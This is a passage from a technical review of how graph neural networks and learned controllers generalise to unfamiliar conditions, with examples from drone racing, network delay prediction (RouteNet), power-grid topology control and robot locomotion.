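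A human pilot, MinChan Kim of South Korea, won when A2RL returned in January 2026. The organisers' press release, published by ITWeb as *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), reports that TII Racing of Abu Dhabi flew the fastest autonomous lap in 12.032 seconds, while the Delft team recorded 12.832. Kim and TII Racing then met in a best-of-nine final. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was tied at four wins each before the last race, in which the autonomous drone hit a gate and could not recover.

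Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told the newspaper that Kim could carry on after a crash and her team's drone could not. Kaufmann and colleagues had noted the same weakness in Swift, whose training ended each simulated flight at the first collision. Al Shehhi also said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb the sensors and make the aircraft lose control. Recordings of a drone flying alone don't capture this turbulence. In a race between four autonomous drones on the same day, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only the fourth completed the track.

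## Predicting delay in networks larger than the testbed

The Zurich and Delft teams could correct their models with recorded flights of the drones they were about to race. Engineers who model a computer network seldom have that option. A useful model has to cover overloaded links, failed equipment and bad configurations, and no operator will cause those on purpose in a network with paying customers. Engineers can cause them safely on a testbed, but a testbed may have only eight routers, while a customer's network can have hundreds or thousands. The model therefore has to work on much larger networks than those it was trained on.

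RouteNet is a family of GNNs that researchers in Barcelona designed for this purpose. Its inputs are the topology (which routers connect to which), the traffic between each pair of routers, and the route that traffic follows. It predicts the average delay of each flow, which here usually means all the traffic from one router to another. To choose routes, an operator or an optimisation program proposes several sets, uses RouteNet to predict the delays, and keeps the best set. RouteNet is thus a learned predictor used by a conventional controller, as in Fugu.

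An optimiser may need to compare many sets of routes, so it needs a fast model of delay. Queueing theory gives answers in milliseconds, but its usual formulas assume that packets arrive independently at random, whereas real traffic comes in bursts. *RouteNet-Erlang* (Ferriol-Galmés, Rusek and colleagues, 2022) reports a worst-case delay error of 6% for its GNN and 68% for a queueing model. Packet-level simulators can handle bursts, but they are slow because they compute the passage of every packet. *RouteNet-Fermi* (Ferriol-Galmés, Paillisse and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulating a 300-node network took about eight hours. Its own model, the successor to RouteNet-Erlang, takes 0.6 seconds for a 110-node network.

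### Flows, queues and links

A graph of routers and cables leaves out the routes, and in simulation a standard GNN on such a graph had an error of 3% on familiar routes and 50% on new ones. RouteNet's graph instead has a node for every flow, every link and every queue. In RouteNet-Fermi, one round of message passing has three steps:

1. A recurrent network goes through the queues and links on each flow's path in order and updates the flow's state at every hop.
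2. Each queue adds up the messages from all the flows that pass through it and updates its own state.
3. Each link updates its state from the queues that feed it.

The model stores 32 numbers for each flow, queue and link, and repeats the round eight times because flows and links affect each other. Suppose flow A sends 2 Gbps (gigabits per second) into a link that can carry only 0.5 Gbps, and the surviving packets then share a 2 Gbps link with flow B, which sends 0.5 Gbps. Only 0.5 Gbps of flow A reaches the shared link, so that link carries 1 Gbps and flow B meets little delay. If the first link did not limit flow A, the shared link would receive 2.5 Gbps and be badly congested. The model can predict flow B's low delay only after information about the first link has reached flow A, the shared queue and then flow B.

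The model uses one set of learned functions for all flows, another for all queues and a third for all links. Like any GNN, it can therefore run on a network of any size, but its predictions may not be correct.

### Counting edges

Even a very simple task can produce a rule that works only on the training graphs. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, analyse a one-layer GNN that counts the edges of a graph. Every node contributes a fixed amount a, plus an amount w for each of its neighbours, and the model adds up the contributions. Each edge makes two nodes neighbours, so for a graph with n nodes and m edges,

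prediction = na + 2mw

With a = 0 and w = ½, the model outputs half the total number of neighbours, which is the right answer for every graph.

Suppose every node in the training graphs has four neighbours. A graph with n nodes then has 2n edges, so any weights that satisfy a + 4w = 2 fit the training data perfectly. One solution is a = 2 and w = 0, which gives 2 per node regardless of its neighbours. On graphs where every node has six neighbours, this rule still predicts 2n edges, but the true number is 3n.

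| Rule | a | w | Prediction with 4 neighbours (truth 2n) | Prediction with 6 neighbours (truth 3n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per node | 2 | 0 | 2n | 2n |
| Half the sum of neighbours | 0 | 1/2 | 2n | 3n |
| An even mixture | 1 | 1/4 | 2n | 2.5n |
| Training from zero weights | 2/9 | 4/9 | 2n | 2.89n |

The last row shows the rule that gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches if every weight starts at zero. (In the actual model, a is the sum of two weights.) Its error on the new graphs is only about 4%, so learning a wrong rule does not always cause large errors. But Yehudai and colleagues prove that if the ratio of nodes to edges is the same in all the training graphs, gradient descent from a random start will miss the correct rule with probability 1. The usual penalty on squared weights does not solve the problem, because the rule in the last row has the smallest sum of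 squares of all the rules that fit these training graphs.

Adding one small graph with five neighbours per node to the training data would help, because only the correct rule fits both that graph and the four-neighbour graphs. Adding graphs with thousands of nodes would not help if every node still had four neighbours. The training data need to vary in the property that will change, just as Orca and Astraea needed training with different base RTTs.

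Deeper GNNs have a similar problem. After d rounds of message passing, a node's output depends on its local pattern, which consists of its number of neighbours, their numbers of neighbours, and so on for d steps. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if every large graph contains a pattern absent from the small ones, some GNN solves the task perfectly on the small graphs but has arbitrarily large error on the large ones. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a GNN.

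To test whether a GNN trained on small graphs works on larger ones, researchers labelled random graphs with the output of a fixed GNN and trained a second GNN to reproduce the labels, so a perfect solution existed for graphs of every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes had a 30% chance of being connected, which gives each node about 13 neighbours. At 150 nodes, the same chance gives about 45 neighbours, and the error rose sharply. When the researchers lowered the chance of a connection to keep the number of neighbours steady, the GNN did much better on the large graphs. In all these experiments, the error on unseen small graphs was close to zero, so an ordinary validation test would not have revealed the problem.

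Computer networks are a fairly favourable case, because a router in a large network need not have many more neighbours than one in a small network. However, the number of flows in each queue can grow. If every router sends traffic to every other, and the average path length and number of neighbours stay the same, going from 10 routers to 300 multiplies the number of flows per link by about 33. Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues expect RouteNet-Fermi to generalise when each queue carries about as many flows as in training, but larger networks may not meet that condition.

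### Remedies from the 2021 challenge

The Graph Neural Networking challenge is an annual competition on using GNNs for computer networks. The 2021 edition asked for a model that could train on simulated networks of up to 50 nodes and predict delays in networks of up to 300. In *Scaling Graph-based Deep Learning models to larger networks*, Ferriol-Galmés, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2021) point out that larger networks also have faster links and longer paths, and that neural networks are unreliable on numbers outside their training range. Their solution replaces such values with quantities that stay in a similar range as the network grows.

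A link's load, the traffic divided by the capacity, is one such quantity. A 1 Gbps link that carries 0.8 Gbps and a 10 Gbps link that carries 8 Gbps both have a load of 0.8. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of packets at a link is load/(1 − load), which is 4 in both cases. But the faster link clears its queue ten times as quickly, so the delay is a tenth as long. If a model is trained only on 1 Gbps links like the first, its training data covers the faster link's load and queue length but not its capacity or shorter delay.

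RouteNet-Fermi uses both of these facts. It takes the load as an input in place of the capacity, and its neural network predicts queue occupancy, the number of bits ahead of a packet, in place of delay. Ordinary arithmetic then gives the delay of the flow:

delay = Σ (queue occupancy + packet size) / capacity

The delay on a path is the sum of the delays on its links. If an 8,000-bit packet arrives behind four others of the same size, its delay is 40 microseconds on a 1 Gbps link and 4 microseconds on a 10 Gbps link. The neural network does not have to learn how delay depends on capacity, because dividing the number of bits by the link's capacity is exact at any speed. Buffer size also limits queue occupancy, however large the computer network is.

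The 2021 solution also predicts queue occupancy, but it expresses capacity as a reference capacity multiplied by a scale factor. During training, a 1 Gbps link appears sometimes as 10 × 100 Mbps and sometimes as 1 × 1 Gbps. The model can then represent a 10 Gbps link as 10 × 1 Gbps. Both numbers appear in training, but never together, so the model will do well only if it has learned that capacity is their product. Using the load avoids this difficulty.

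For longer paths, the 2021 solution splits any path that exceeds a maximum length. The recurrent network processes the pieces in order, starting each from the final state of the previous one. An ordinary recurrent network would give the same output if it processed the whole path at once, so it is hard to see how splitting improves accuracy. Adding up the delays link by link probably matters more, because it allows the total to exceed any delay in the training data.

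The table gives the average delay errors on simulated networks. The 2021 solution has no published version without the remedies, so the comparison comes from RouteNet-Fermi.

| Model | Training networks | Test networks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 solution | 25–50 nodes | 50–99 nodes | 4.5% |
| 2021 solution | 25–50 nodes | Larger, up to 300 nodes | About 10% |
| RouteNet-Fermi with load and queue occupancy | 5–10 nodes | 50–300 nodes | 6.24% |
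| RouteNet-Fermi with queue occupancy but raw capacity | 5–10 nodes | 50–300 nodes | 17.63% |

RouteNet-Fermi's error fell by about two-thirds when the load replaced the raw capacity as an input. But this change had no significant effect in a version that predicted the delay directly, probably because that version still has to output delays outside its training range, even when all its inputs are similar to those seen in training. The remedies for inputs and outputs therefore seem to work best together.

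RouteNet-Erlang did poorly in the same test, but it is an imperfect example of a model without the remedies because it represented capacity in its own scale-independent way and assumed that all flows through the same queue have the same delay. That assumption fails when one flow sends steadily and another sends in bursts.

RouteNet-Fermi needed little training data. After training on only 25 simulated networks of 5 to 10 nodes, its average error on the large networks was 11%, compared with 6.24% after training on 10,000. This suggests that much of its ability to handle larger networks comes from the structure of the model, including the formula for delay. However, the researchers increased link capacities and traffic along with the size of the network, which made the test easier because it would tend to keep the loads within the range seen in training.

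### Errors on real routers

All the errors in the table measure the difference from a simulator, OMNeT++. They say nothing about how well the simulator matches real equipment.

Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues tested RouteNet-Fermi on a hardware testbed of eight Huawei routers. They recorded 1,000 combinations of topology, routes, queue settings and traffic, trained the model on 800 and tested it on the other 200. The average error was 11.0%, compared with between 2% and 5% for each type of traffic in simulation. Real routers therefore seem harder to predict, although the simulated and hardware networks were not the same. The hardware test did not include transfer from a simulator or networks larger than those in training.

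*RouteNet-Gauss* (Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues, 2025) then measured the simulator's error by running the same traffic through OMNeT++ and a testbed of the same eight-router type. In this preliminary comparison, the error in average delay was 54% for one kind of artificial traffic and 47% for another. A model that matched this simulator perfectly would have the same error on the real routers.

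RouteNet-Gauss, the paper's own model, is trained on data from the testbed instead. It also predicts each flow's delay in every time window, 100 milliseconds long by default, whereas RouteNet-Fermi gives one average for the whole period. The training and test data came from 11 network layouts of five to eight routers. The table gives the main results for average delay, including a test with traffic modelled on recordings from a real network.

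| Traffic | Model | Average error (%) | Average error (microseconds) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular bursts | OMNeT++ | 53.7 | 63.5 | −4.34 |
| Regular bursts | RouteNet-Gauss | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.94 |
| Several overlapping burst patterns | OMNeT++ | 56.1 | 67.8 | −4.51 |
| Several overlapping burst patterns | RouteNet-Gauss | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| Based on real recordings | OMNeT++ | 55.8 | 57.4 | 0.94 |
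| Based on real recordings | RouteNet-Gauss | 13.0 | 44.6 | 0.08 |

R² measures how well predictions follow the variation in the true delays. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse. The preliminary figures for OMNeT++ differ from the main ones, especially in R², which was 0.72 and 0.997 in the preliminary comparison. Güemes-Palau and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The preliminary R² may have measured only correlation, which ignores a constant error.

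The results with artificial traffic also suggest that much of the simulator's error is constant. OMNeT++ was off by 60 to 69 microseconds for average delay, median delay and the slowest 1% of packets. Real devices may add a fairly steady processing delay that the simulator leaves out. If so, adding a fixed correction to the simulator, a much simpler version of Swift's residual models, might remove much of the error. Güemes-Palau and colleagues compared RouteNet-Gauss only with the uncorrected simulator, so it's unclear how much of the improvement required a neural network.

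On the traffic based on real recordings, RouteNet-Gauss has a lower percentage error, but the simulator has a much higher R². Suppose three routes have true delays of 100, 110 and 400 microseconds. A simulator that is always 55 microseconds too low predicts 45, 55 and 345, with an average error of 40%. A model that predicts 105 for every route has an average error of only 28%. The simulator would still be more useful to an operator choosing between routes, because it puts them in the right order and shows which one is congested.

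RouteNet-Gauss shows some of this weakness on the recorded traffic. Its delay predictions for the slowest 1% of packets were off by 270 microseconds on average, compared with 91 for the simulator. These long delays matter to an operator trying to avoid congestion. However, RouteNet-Gauss is much faster. It needed 2.4 seconds for a scenario with 50 million packets, while the fastest simulator in the comparison needed more than 1,000.

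### Size and hardware tested separately

Güemes-Palau and colleagues also tested RouteNet-Gauss on networks of up to 110 nodes, where its error stayed between 5% and 7%. The testbed has at most eight nodes, so they used simulated data for both training and testing. The training networks had five to eight nodes, and the larger test networks came from a public collection of real network layouts. This experiment shows that the model can reproduce the simulator's delays on larger networks, and the testbed results show that it can learn the delays of real routers on small ones, but no experiment tested it on larger networks of real routers.

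Güemes-Palau and colleagues argue that the source of the data does not affect how well the model generalises to larger networks. This has some basis because a queue fills and empties in much the same way wherever it is, and the model has the same structure whether its data come from a simulator or from hardware. But a model trained on hardware data also learns effects that the simulator lacks, and some of these might change with network size. For example, a large network may use different routers in its core, with other buffer sizes and processing delays.

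The test also provides little evidence about long paths. The longest path in the training data passed through five routers, and the longest in the 110-node network passed through six. That small increase may be realistic, since path length often grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, but some networks are long chains or rings with much longer paths.

The researchers could partly test size and hardware together on their existing equipment by training on layouts of five or six routers and testing on layouts of eight. A few measurements from the customer's own network might also help. In Yehudai and colleagues' synthetic experiments, adding even one labelled large graph to the training data improved the results significantly. An operator could supply measurements from normal service, although these would include few failures or overloads.

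The lack of hardware tests extends beyond RouteNet. *From Simulation to Deep Learning* (Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues, 2026), a survey of performance models for wired networks, lists "simulation-dominated evaluation" among the field's trends and challenges. It also proposes future research on making better use of simulated data to train models for real networks.

### Unseen traffic, protocols and equipment

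RouteNet-Fermi takes each flow's traffic type and that type's parameters as inputs, and it can't generalise to types it wasn't trained on. RouteNet-Gauss avoids this restriction by representing each flow with its data rate and packet rate in each window. But it uses absolute rates, so Güemes-Palau and colleagues expect it to predict less accurately when traffic differs greatly from the training data. Using the load solved this problem for links, and they propose a similar remedy for flows.

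A more serious limit is that the published tests of RouteNet-Gauss used UDP, a protocol in which the sender does not slow down when the network is congested. Most Internet traffic uses TCP, with a congestion controller such as Cubic or BBR. The model can treat UDP traffic as given and calculate the delay, but under TCP the delay or loss also changes the traffic, and different controllers respond differently. If an optimiser moved a large TCP flow to an emptier route, the flow might speed up and fill it.

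Güemes-Palau and colleagues believe RouteNet-Gauss could handle TCP without fundamental changes to its structure. Its inputs would have to include the congestion controller each flow uses and how much data the receiver can accept, and its training data would have to include TCP traffic. They suggest that combining many small flows would make the problem easier, because many transfers finish before congestion control has any effect. They have not yet tested these changes.

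Güemes-Palau and colleagues also expect the model to work only with routers and switches similar to those in the testbed where it was trained. A network with devices from another manufacturer would probably need new measurements, though starting from an already trained model should reduce how many. Operators replace hardware fairly seldom, so the extra measurement may be manageable for a single network, but a vendor whose customers all have different equipment would have to do more of it.

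A model that predicts delay accurately on average might still not be good enough for an optimiser, because the optimiser's search favours routes whose delays the model underestimates. The same bias affects policies trained in a simulator. The tests of RouteNet-Fermi and RouteNet-Gauss measured errors on networks and routes that the researchers had chosen or generated in advance. A more direct test would let an optimiser choose routes with each model, run them on the testbed, and compare the resulting delays.

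## Power-grid control when lines go out of service

Electricity divides among all the available paths in a power grid, with more flowing where resistance is lower, so a grid operator can't choose its route the way the operator of a computer network can choose the route of traffic. When a line goes out of service, its power moves to the remaining lines at once and may overload them. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if it disconnects, still more power moves to the lines that are left. Operators therefore try to keep the grid secure against the loss of any single component, a standard known as N-1.

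The usual remedy for an overload is redispatch, an expensive measure in which some power stations produce more and others less. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) cites an estimate from the European energy regulators' agency that congestion cost about 4 billion euros in 2023. Topology control instead changes how the parts of the existing grid connect, at almost no cost.

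### Switching connections inside a substation

Lines, generators and loads (the towns and factories that consume power) connect at substations to metal bars called busbars. A substation with two busbars can work as a single junction or as two separate ones.

Suppose two 45-megawatt (MW) generators and two lines to the same city are connected to one busbar. Line A has half the resistance of line B, so line A carries 60 MW and line B carries 30 MW. If each line can safely carry 50 MW, line A is overloaded. The operator can move one generator and line B to a second busbar that is disconnected from the first. Each line then carries 45 MW, and both generators produce as much as before. But the failure of either line would now cut off a generator, so a real operator would want more than one line on each busbar.

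Good splits are hard to find, partly because there are so many options. Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) note in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that a substation with n connected objects has 2ⁿ ways of dividing them between two busbars. Ten objects can be divided in 1,024 ways, half of them mirror images of the other half. Each split also changes the flows on distant lines, so evaluating it requires calculating its effect on the whole grid.

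### Grid2Op and simulated trials

Most research on learned topology control uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator. RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) in 2019. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) describe the rules in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. The simulator works through prepared records of supply and demand in five-minute steps. By default, the controller may reconfigure one substation per step and must then wait before changing the same one again. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and the run ends if any load or generator loses its connection.

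Grid2Op also lets a controller calculate the likely effect of an action before taking it. Nearly every successful competition entry has used this function, and some needed little else. Whenever a line was in danger, the runner-up in one 2021 contest simulated all 208 actions on a shortlist and took the one with the lowest peak loading. A similar search came second in 2022, and its designers also tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on the search.

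De Jong and colleagues used this kind of search as an expert for a neural network to imitate. Their greedy expert tries every permitted action and picks the one that most reduces the highest line loading. Their N-1 expert also tries every action, but compares actions by the highest loading that would follow the loss of any one line. A greedy decision took 0.68 seconds on a laptop processor and an N-1 decision took 4.7 seconds, while the graph models took 3 to 4 milliseconds. Even the N-1 expert is easily fast enough for a five-minute step on a small grid, but a large grid has far more actions to try and more possible outages to check for each action.

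The study used a standard test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The training data came from the complete grid and six versions of it, each with a different line missing. To test the models on unfamiliar grid structures, the researchers used two more versions, one without line 1 and one without line 3. For every generator, load and line end, the models predict whether the expert would switch it to the other busbar. A final step replaces the prediction with the nearest permitted action.

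### The objects that a switch could connect

The usual graph for this task has a node for every generator, load and line end. An edge joins two nodes if they are on the same busbar or are the two ends of one line. In each round of message passing, node u updates its numbers h(u) by the rule

h′(u) = σ( W_self h(u) + W_neighbour Σ h(v) + b )

Here v stands for each neighbour of u, the W terms are learned matrices, b is a learned list of constants and σ is a simple nonlinear function.

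This graph shows only the current connections, but the model must choose among possible ones. Suppose one end of a line is on busbar 1 with a generator, and a large load is on busbar 2 of the same substation. Whether to move the line end depends on the load as much as on the generator. The line end receives a message from the generator in one round, but information about the load can reach it only through the rest of the grid. The model also can't distinguish a load on the other busbar from one in a distant substation. De Jong and colleagues call this the busbar information asymmetry.

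Their solution is a graph with three types of edge, each with its own weights:

h′(u) = σ( W_self h(u) + W_same Σ_same h(v) + W_other Σ_other h(v) + W_line h(w) + b )

Σ_same sums over the objects on u's own busbar, and Σ_other sums over those on the other busbar of the same substation. When u is one end of a line, w is the other end. Generators and loads have no w term. The line end now receives the load's message in one round, and the separate weights identify the load as an object that a switch could connect.

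Fabrizio and colleagues instead make each power line a node and give it the data from both busbars at both ends, so the graph needs only one type of edge.

### Accuracy with unseen outages

The table shows how often each model chose the expert's action on days held back from training. It includes a fully connected network, which receives the same data as one long list. All figures are averages over five trained models.

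| Test data | Fully connected network (%) | Usual graph (%) | Graph with three edge types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar grids, all cases | 76.6 | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Familiar grids, no substation split | 94.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| Familiar grids, at least one split | 61.3 | 54.8 | 64.1 |
| Unseen line outages | 34.7 | 61.1 | 65.1 |

The second and third rows are good evidence that the asymmetry causes the usual graph's poor result. When no substation is split, all objects in a substation are on the same busbar, so the usual graph leaves nothing out and the three models score about the same. Once a substation is split, the usual graph scores more than nine points below the graph with three edge types. Shorter message paths might also have helped the new graph, but it seldom reduced the distance between the two farthest nodes.

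On outages that were not in the training data, the fully connected network lost 42 points and the graph models lost 12 or 13. This is probably because the fully connected network has separate weights for each line's place in the list. Its training included no outages of line 1, and what it learned from outages of other lines did not help with line 1. A graph model applies the same weights to every line end, so a missing line looks much the same wherever it is.

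The graph models still fell well short of one trained on the outages. A model with three edge types reached 80.7% when trained on outages of lines 1 and 3, over 15 points more than the one trained without them.

### Days completed with unseen outages

De Jong and colleagues then let the models run the simulated grid. Twice a day, an opponent program disconnected one of the unfamiliar lines for four hours. The table gives the percentage of days on which the grid kept running until the end of the day.

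| Use of the model | Fully connected network | Usual graph | Three edge types | Three edge types, trained on these outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | 83.7 | 86.1 | 88.0 | 92.7 |
| Simulates its action first | 87.9 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 95.0 |
| Simulates first, greedy expert takes over | 93.2 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 97.8 |
| Simulates first, N-1 expert takes over | 94.5 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 98.5 |

In the second row, the controller does nothing if the simulation shows that the model's action would push a line's loading beyond its limit. In the last two rows, an expert also takes over whenever a line is already overloaded. For comparison, a controller that never acted completed 54.2% of days, while the greedy expert alone completed 86.3% and the N-1 expert alone completed 93.1%.

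The fully connected network matched the expert's action only about a third of the time, yet it completed 83.7% of days. De Jong and colleagues suggest two reasons. Several actions are often good enough, so the network can differ from the expert, which counts as an error in the accuracy test, without harming the grid. In one check, a graph model was right 93% of the time when the most similar recorded situation had the same expert action, but only 44% of the time when it had a different action. The expert may choose differently in nearly identical situations. Difficult days also produce many unusual situations, so a model can make a large share of its errors on a few days.

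The test conditions probably helped too. The opponent disconnected lines for only eight hours a day, so for the other sixteen the models were usually running the complete grid, as in training. Each day also started from the default arrangement, with no substation split, so the effects of a mistake could not build up for longer than a day. Within a day, the controller could apparently often recover from mistakes, which limits the compounding of errors that imitation learning is prone to.

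With the N-1 expert as backup, the fully connected network came within a point of the graph with three edge types, because the expert handles the dangerous situations in which a better model would help most. The combination also did better than the expert alone, possibly because the researchers removed the expert's failed days from the training data, so the models imitated only its successes. Training on the right outages still cut the share of failed days from 4.6% to 1.5%, far more than any choice of graph did.

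These results may overstate the benefit of simulating an action before taking it. Grid2Op calculates both the simulated check and the actual outcome, so the check's main source of error is the forecast of supply and demand. On a real grid, the operator's model would also differ from the physical equipment.

The unseen outages were also somewhat easier than the familiar ones. Without any control, the grid survived 54.2% of days with outages of lines 1 and 3, compared with 46.6% with outages of the six lines used in training. The controller using the graph with three edge types completed about 88% of days in both cases when it acted directly, but because the unseen outages were easier, their unfamiliarity may still have hurt its performance. The fully connected network's result fell from 86.3% to 83.7% despite the easier test. The study tested only two unseen lines and did not use the other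 12 for outage training or testing, so it can't show how much the results depend on which line fails.

### Ten graphs compared at Karlsruhe

A comparison from September 2026 ranks the graphs differently. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology trained controllers on ten graphs of a 14-substation grid, along with a baseline network that used no graph. They trained every version five times, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and set of actions. The table shows some of the results.

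| Representation | What it contains | Test episodes completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Substation graph | A node for each busbar in use, an edge for each line | 96.7 ± 1.9 |
| Usual graph | Present connections between objects | 96.2 ± 1.2 |
| Outage graph | A node for each line; edges show how much power moves to another line if one fails | 94.8 ± 1.8 |
| Three edge types | Present and possible connections | 93.3 ± 1.8 |
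| No graph | One long list | 92.9 ± 6.4 |
| Element graph | A node for every piece of equipment, with all possible connections | 86.7 ± 4.2 |

The substation and element graphs come from *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025). The substation graph is the most compact of the physical graphs. Three other graphs also had lower averages than the baseline, at 88.1%, 90.0% and 92.4%. The baseline's results varied so much between training runs that five runs are too few to show that any of these graphs is worse than no graph. The substation graph's lead over the graph with three edge types is better supported, at nearly three times its standard error, but with so many comparisons, some gaps that large could arise by chance.

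The usual graph beat the one with three edge types in the Karlsruhe study, the reverse of what de Jong and colleagues found. The models' structure may explain much of this difference. In the imitation study, each node had to decide whether its own object should switch, so a node that received no information about the other busbar was at a disadvantage. The Karlsruhe controllers average the numbers from all the nodes, including objects on both busbars even if no edge joins them, and an ordinary neural network uses that average to choose the action. De Jong and colleagues had already suggested that the usual graph worked well in earlier research because those models combined graph layers with other kinds of layers.

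The controllers also learned in different ways. An imitation learner gets the correct answer for every object in every recorded situation, which gives it plenty of data for learning what each type of edge means. A reinforcement learner has only the reward to learn from, and a more detailed graph gives it more to learn. At Karlsruhe, controllers using the element graph, which also includes possible connections, learned slowly and had larger drops in performance late in training. But the researchers used the same training settings for every graph, and controllers using the detailed graphs might have done better with settings chosen for those graphs.

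The tests also measured different things. Degenkolb and colleagues used new records of supply and demand, and reported no test on a grid with unfamiliar lines removed. In the imitation study, too, the choice of graph hardly mattered when the grid was complete. Acting directly, the models completed 96.3% of days with the fully connected network, 95.4% with the usual graph and 96.7% with three edge types. A different training method could easily reverse such small differences. Graphs had a large advantage only with unseen outages, and nobody seems to have tested the substation graph under those conditions.

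Fabrizio and colleagues report a much larger effect from their graph network. Over ten validation episodes of up to 8,064 steps, their controller lasted an average of 1,206 steps without the graph network, little better than the 998 steps for doing nothing. A version that kept the graph network but lacked another component lasted 5,667 steps. But their system has a separate controller for each power line, and without the graph network each one receives data only about its own line. The result shows that these controllers need information about the rest of the grid, but it doesn't show which graph supplies that information best.

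### Batteries on reconfigured grids

Learned controllers can also run batteries on the distribution grids that supply homes and businesses. Operators rearrange these grids to restore supply after a fault, which changes how a battery affects the voltage elsewhere. In *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to charge batteries when electricity is cheap and discharge them when it is expensive, while keeping voltages within limits. They compared three kinds of GNN with an ordinary neural network on simulated grids of 34 and 69 nodes. After training, they moved one or two connections, or a whole branch, and tested the controllers without retraining them.

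On the rearranged 69-node grid, voltages went less far outside the limits with all three graph controllers than with the ordinary network. This advantage was less consistent on the smaller grid. Results for the number of violations were more mixed. On the original 69-node grid, the ordinary network averaged 77 violations and the graph controllers averaged 54, 33 and 151, though the 151 may reflect a failed training run.

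The graph controllers had no consistent advantage in cost. Most controllers, including the ordinary network, saved nearly as much money after the grid was rearranged as before, whereas the fully connected network's accuracy collapsed when lines were missing. The results differ because the best time to charge a battery depends largely on the price of electricity, which rearranging the grid does not affect, while the best way to split a substation depends directly on which lines are working. However, in two of the six rearrangements of the 34-node grid, one graph controller's savings fell from about 73% to about 55% of those of an optimiser with perfect foresight.

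Only the graph controllers could run on a grid with a different number of nodes, and they did badly. When trained on 34 nodes and tested on 69, they achieved about 30% of the optimiser's savings. When trained on 69 and tested on 34, they achieved about 50%, and one of them led to higher costs than leaving the batteries unused.

### GridOptions in the Dutch control room

The Dutch transmission operator TenneT, which employs de Jong and Viebahn, has built a tool for topology control on real grid data. It contains no learned controller. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe its first version, which advises operators on the evening before each day of operation. It covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations (eight, according to de Jong and colleagues) and works as follows:

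1. It calculates the flows for every relevant topology at every time step of the next day, including the effect of outages, with a fast approximation that ignores voltage limits.
2. It keeps the topologies that stay free of overloads for longest.
3. It treats each topology at each time step as a point on a map, with a cost for switching and for heavily loaded lines, and finds the cheapest path through the day. It repeats this with different weights on the costs.
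4. It selects 20 to 30 varied plans and checks them with the full power-flow software that the operators already use.
5. The operator compares the plans and chooses one.

The tool accepts a split only if each busbar keeps at least two branches (lines or transformers), which rules out the split in the two-generator example. De Jong and colleagues report that even simple strategies from GridOptions could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. An hour's wait is acceptable the evening before but too long for decisions during the day. TenneT's developers have proposed using machine learning to speed up the calculation.

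Conventional methods are also getting faster. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that groups consecutive hours with the same topology into blocks, which leaves few enough combinations to check them all. On TenneT's data for a highly congested day, it found every best trade-off between line loading, switching and complexity in under three minutes, not counting the initial flow calculations. These included plans with few switches and no predicted overloads that an evolutionary search had missed. The guarantee covers only the topologies and switching limits that the operator sets in advance, and the flow calculation is again an approximation. Even so, the algorithm is a harder baseline for learned controllers to beat than doing nothing or a greedy search, and it leaves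 them little to improve when planning a small region a day ahead.

No learned topology controller appears to be in service on a transmission grid. NESO, the British electricity system operator, found that topology optimisation tools, learned or not, are still in test environments or give control rooms only limited support. It also found them too slow for use within the day, especially when they calculate voltages in full. A trained model could help most with these within-day decisions, by proposing a few actions for slower software to check before the operator switches anything.

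## One graph controller for many robot bodies and teams

When a power line fails, a grid controller has to work on a graph that may not have appeared in its training. Robot controllers have a similar problem when a leg stops working, engineers reuse a policy on a machine with more joints, or one member of a team breaks down. Researchers use graphs to represent both single robots and teams. For a single robot, the nodes are joints or limbs, and the edges show which ones are attached. For a team, each node is a robot, and an edge joins two robots that can see each other or exchange messages.

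### Shared weights across limbs

*NerveNet* (2018) describes a policy that runs a GNN on the robot's skeleton, so it can control robots with different numbers of motors. At every time step, the policy works as follows:

1. A small network converts each joint's readings, such as its angle and velocity, into a list of numbers.
2. Neighbouring joints exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, and each joint updates its numbers after every round.
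3. Another small network converts each joint's final numbers into a command for its motor.

Joints of the same type can share network weights. A simulated centipede repeats the same torso segment and pair of legs along its body, so every hip can use the same output network, and practice with one hip improves the control of all of them. Making the centipede longer adds nodes to the graph but no new weights.

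On standard simulated robots with fixed bodies, NerveNet did about as well as the best existing methods. Its main advantage was transfer. *NerveNet* reports that policies trained on a body of one size could control bodies of other sizes, even without further training. *NerveNet* attributes this to the graph, which encodes how the limbs connect. But the shared weights might explain the result equally well, because they let a policy run on a larger body regardless of which edges the graph has.

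### Replacing the skeleton with other graphs

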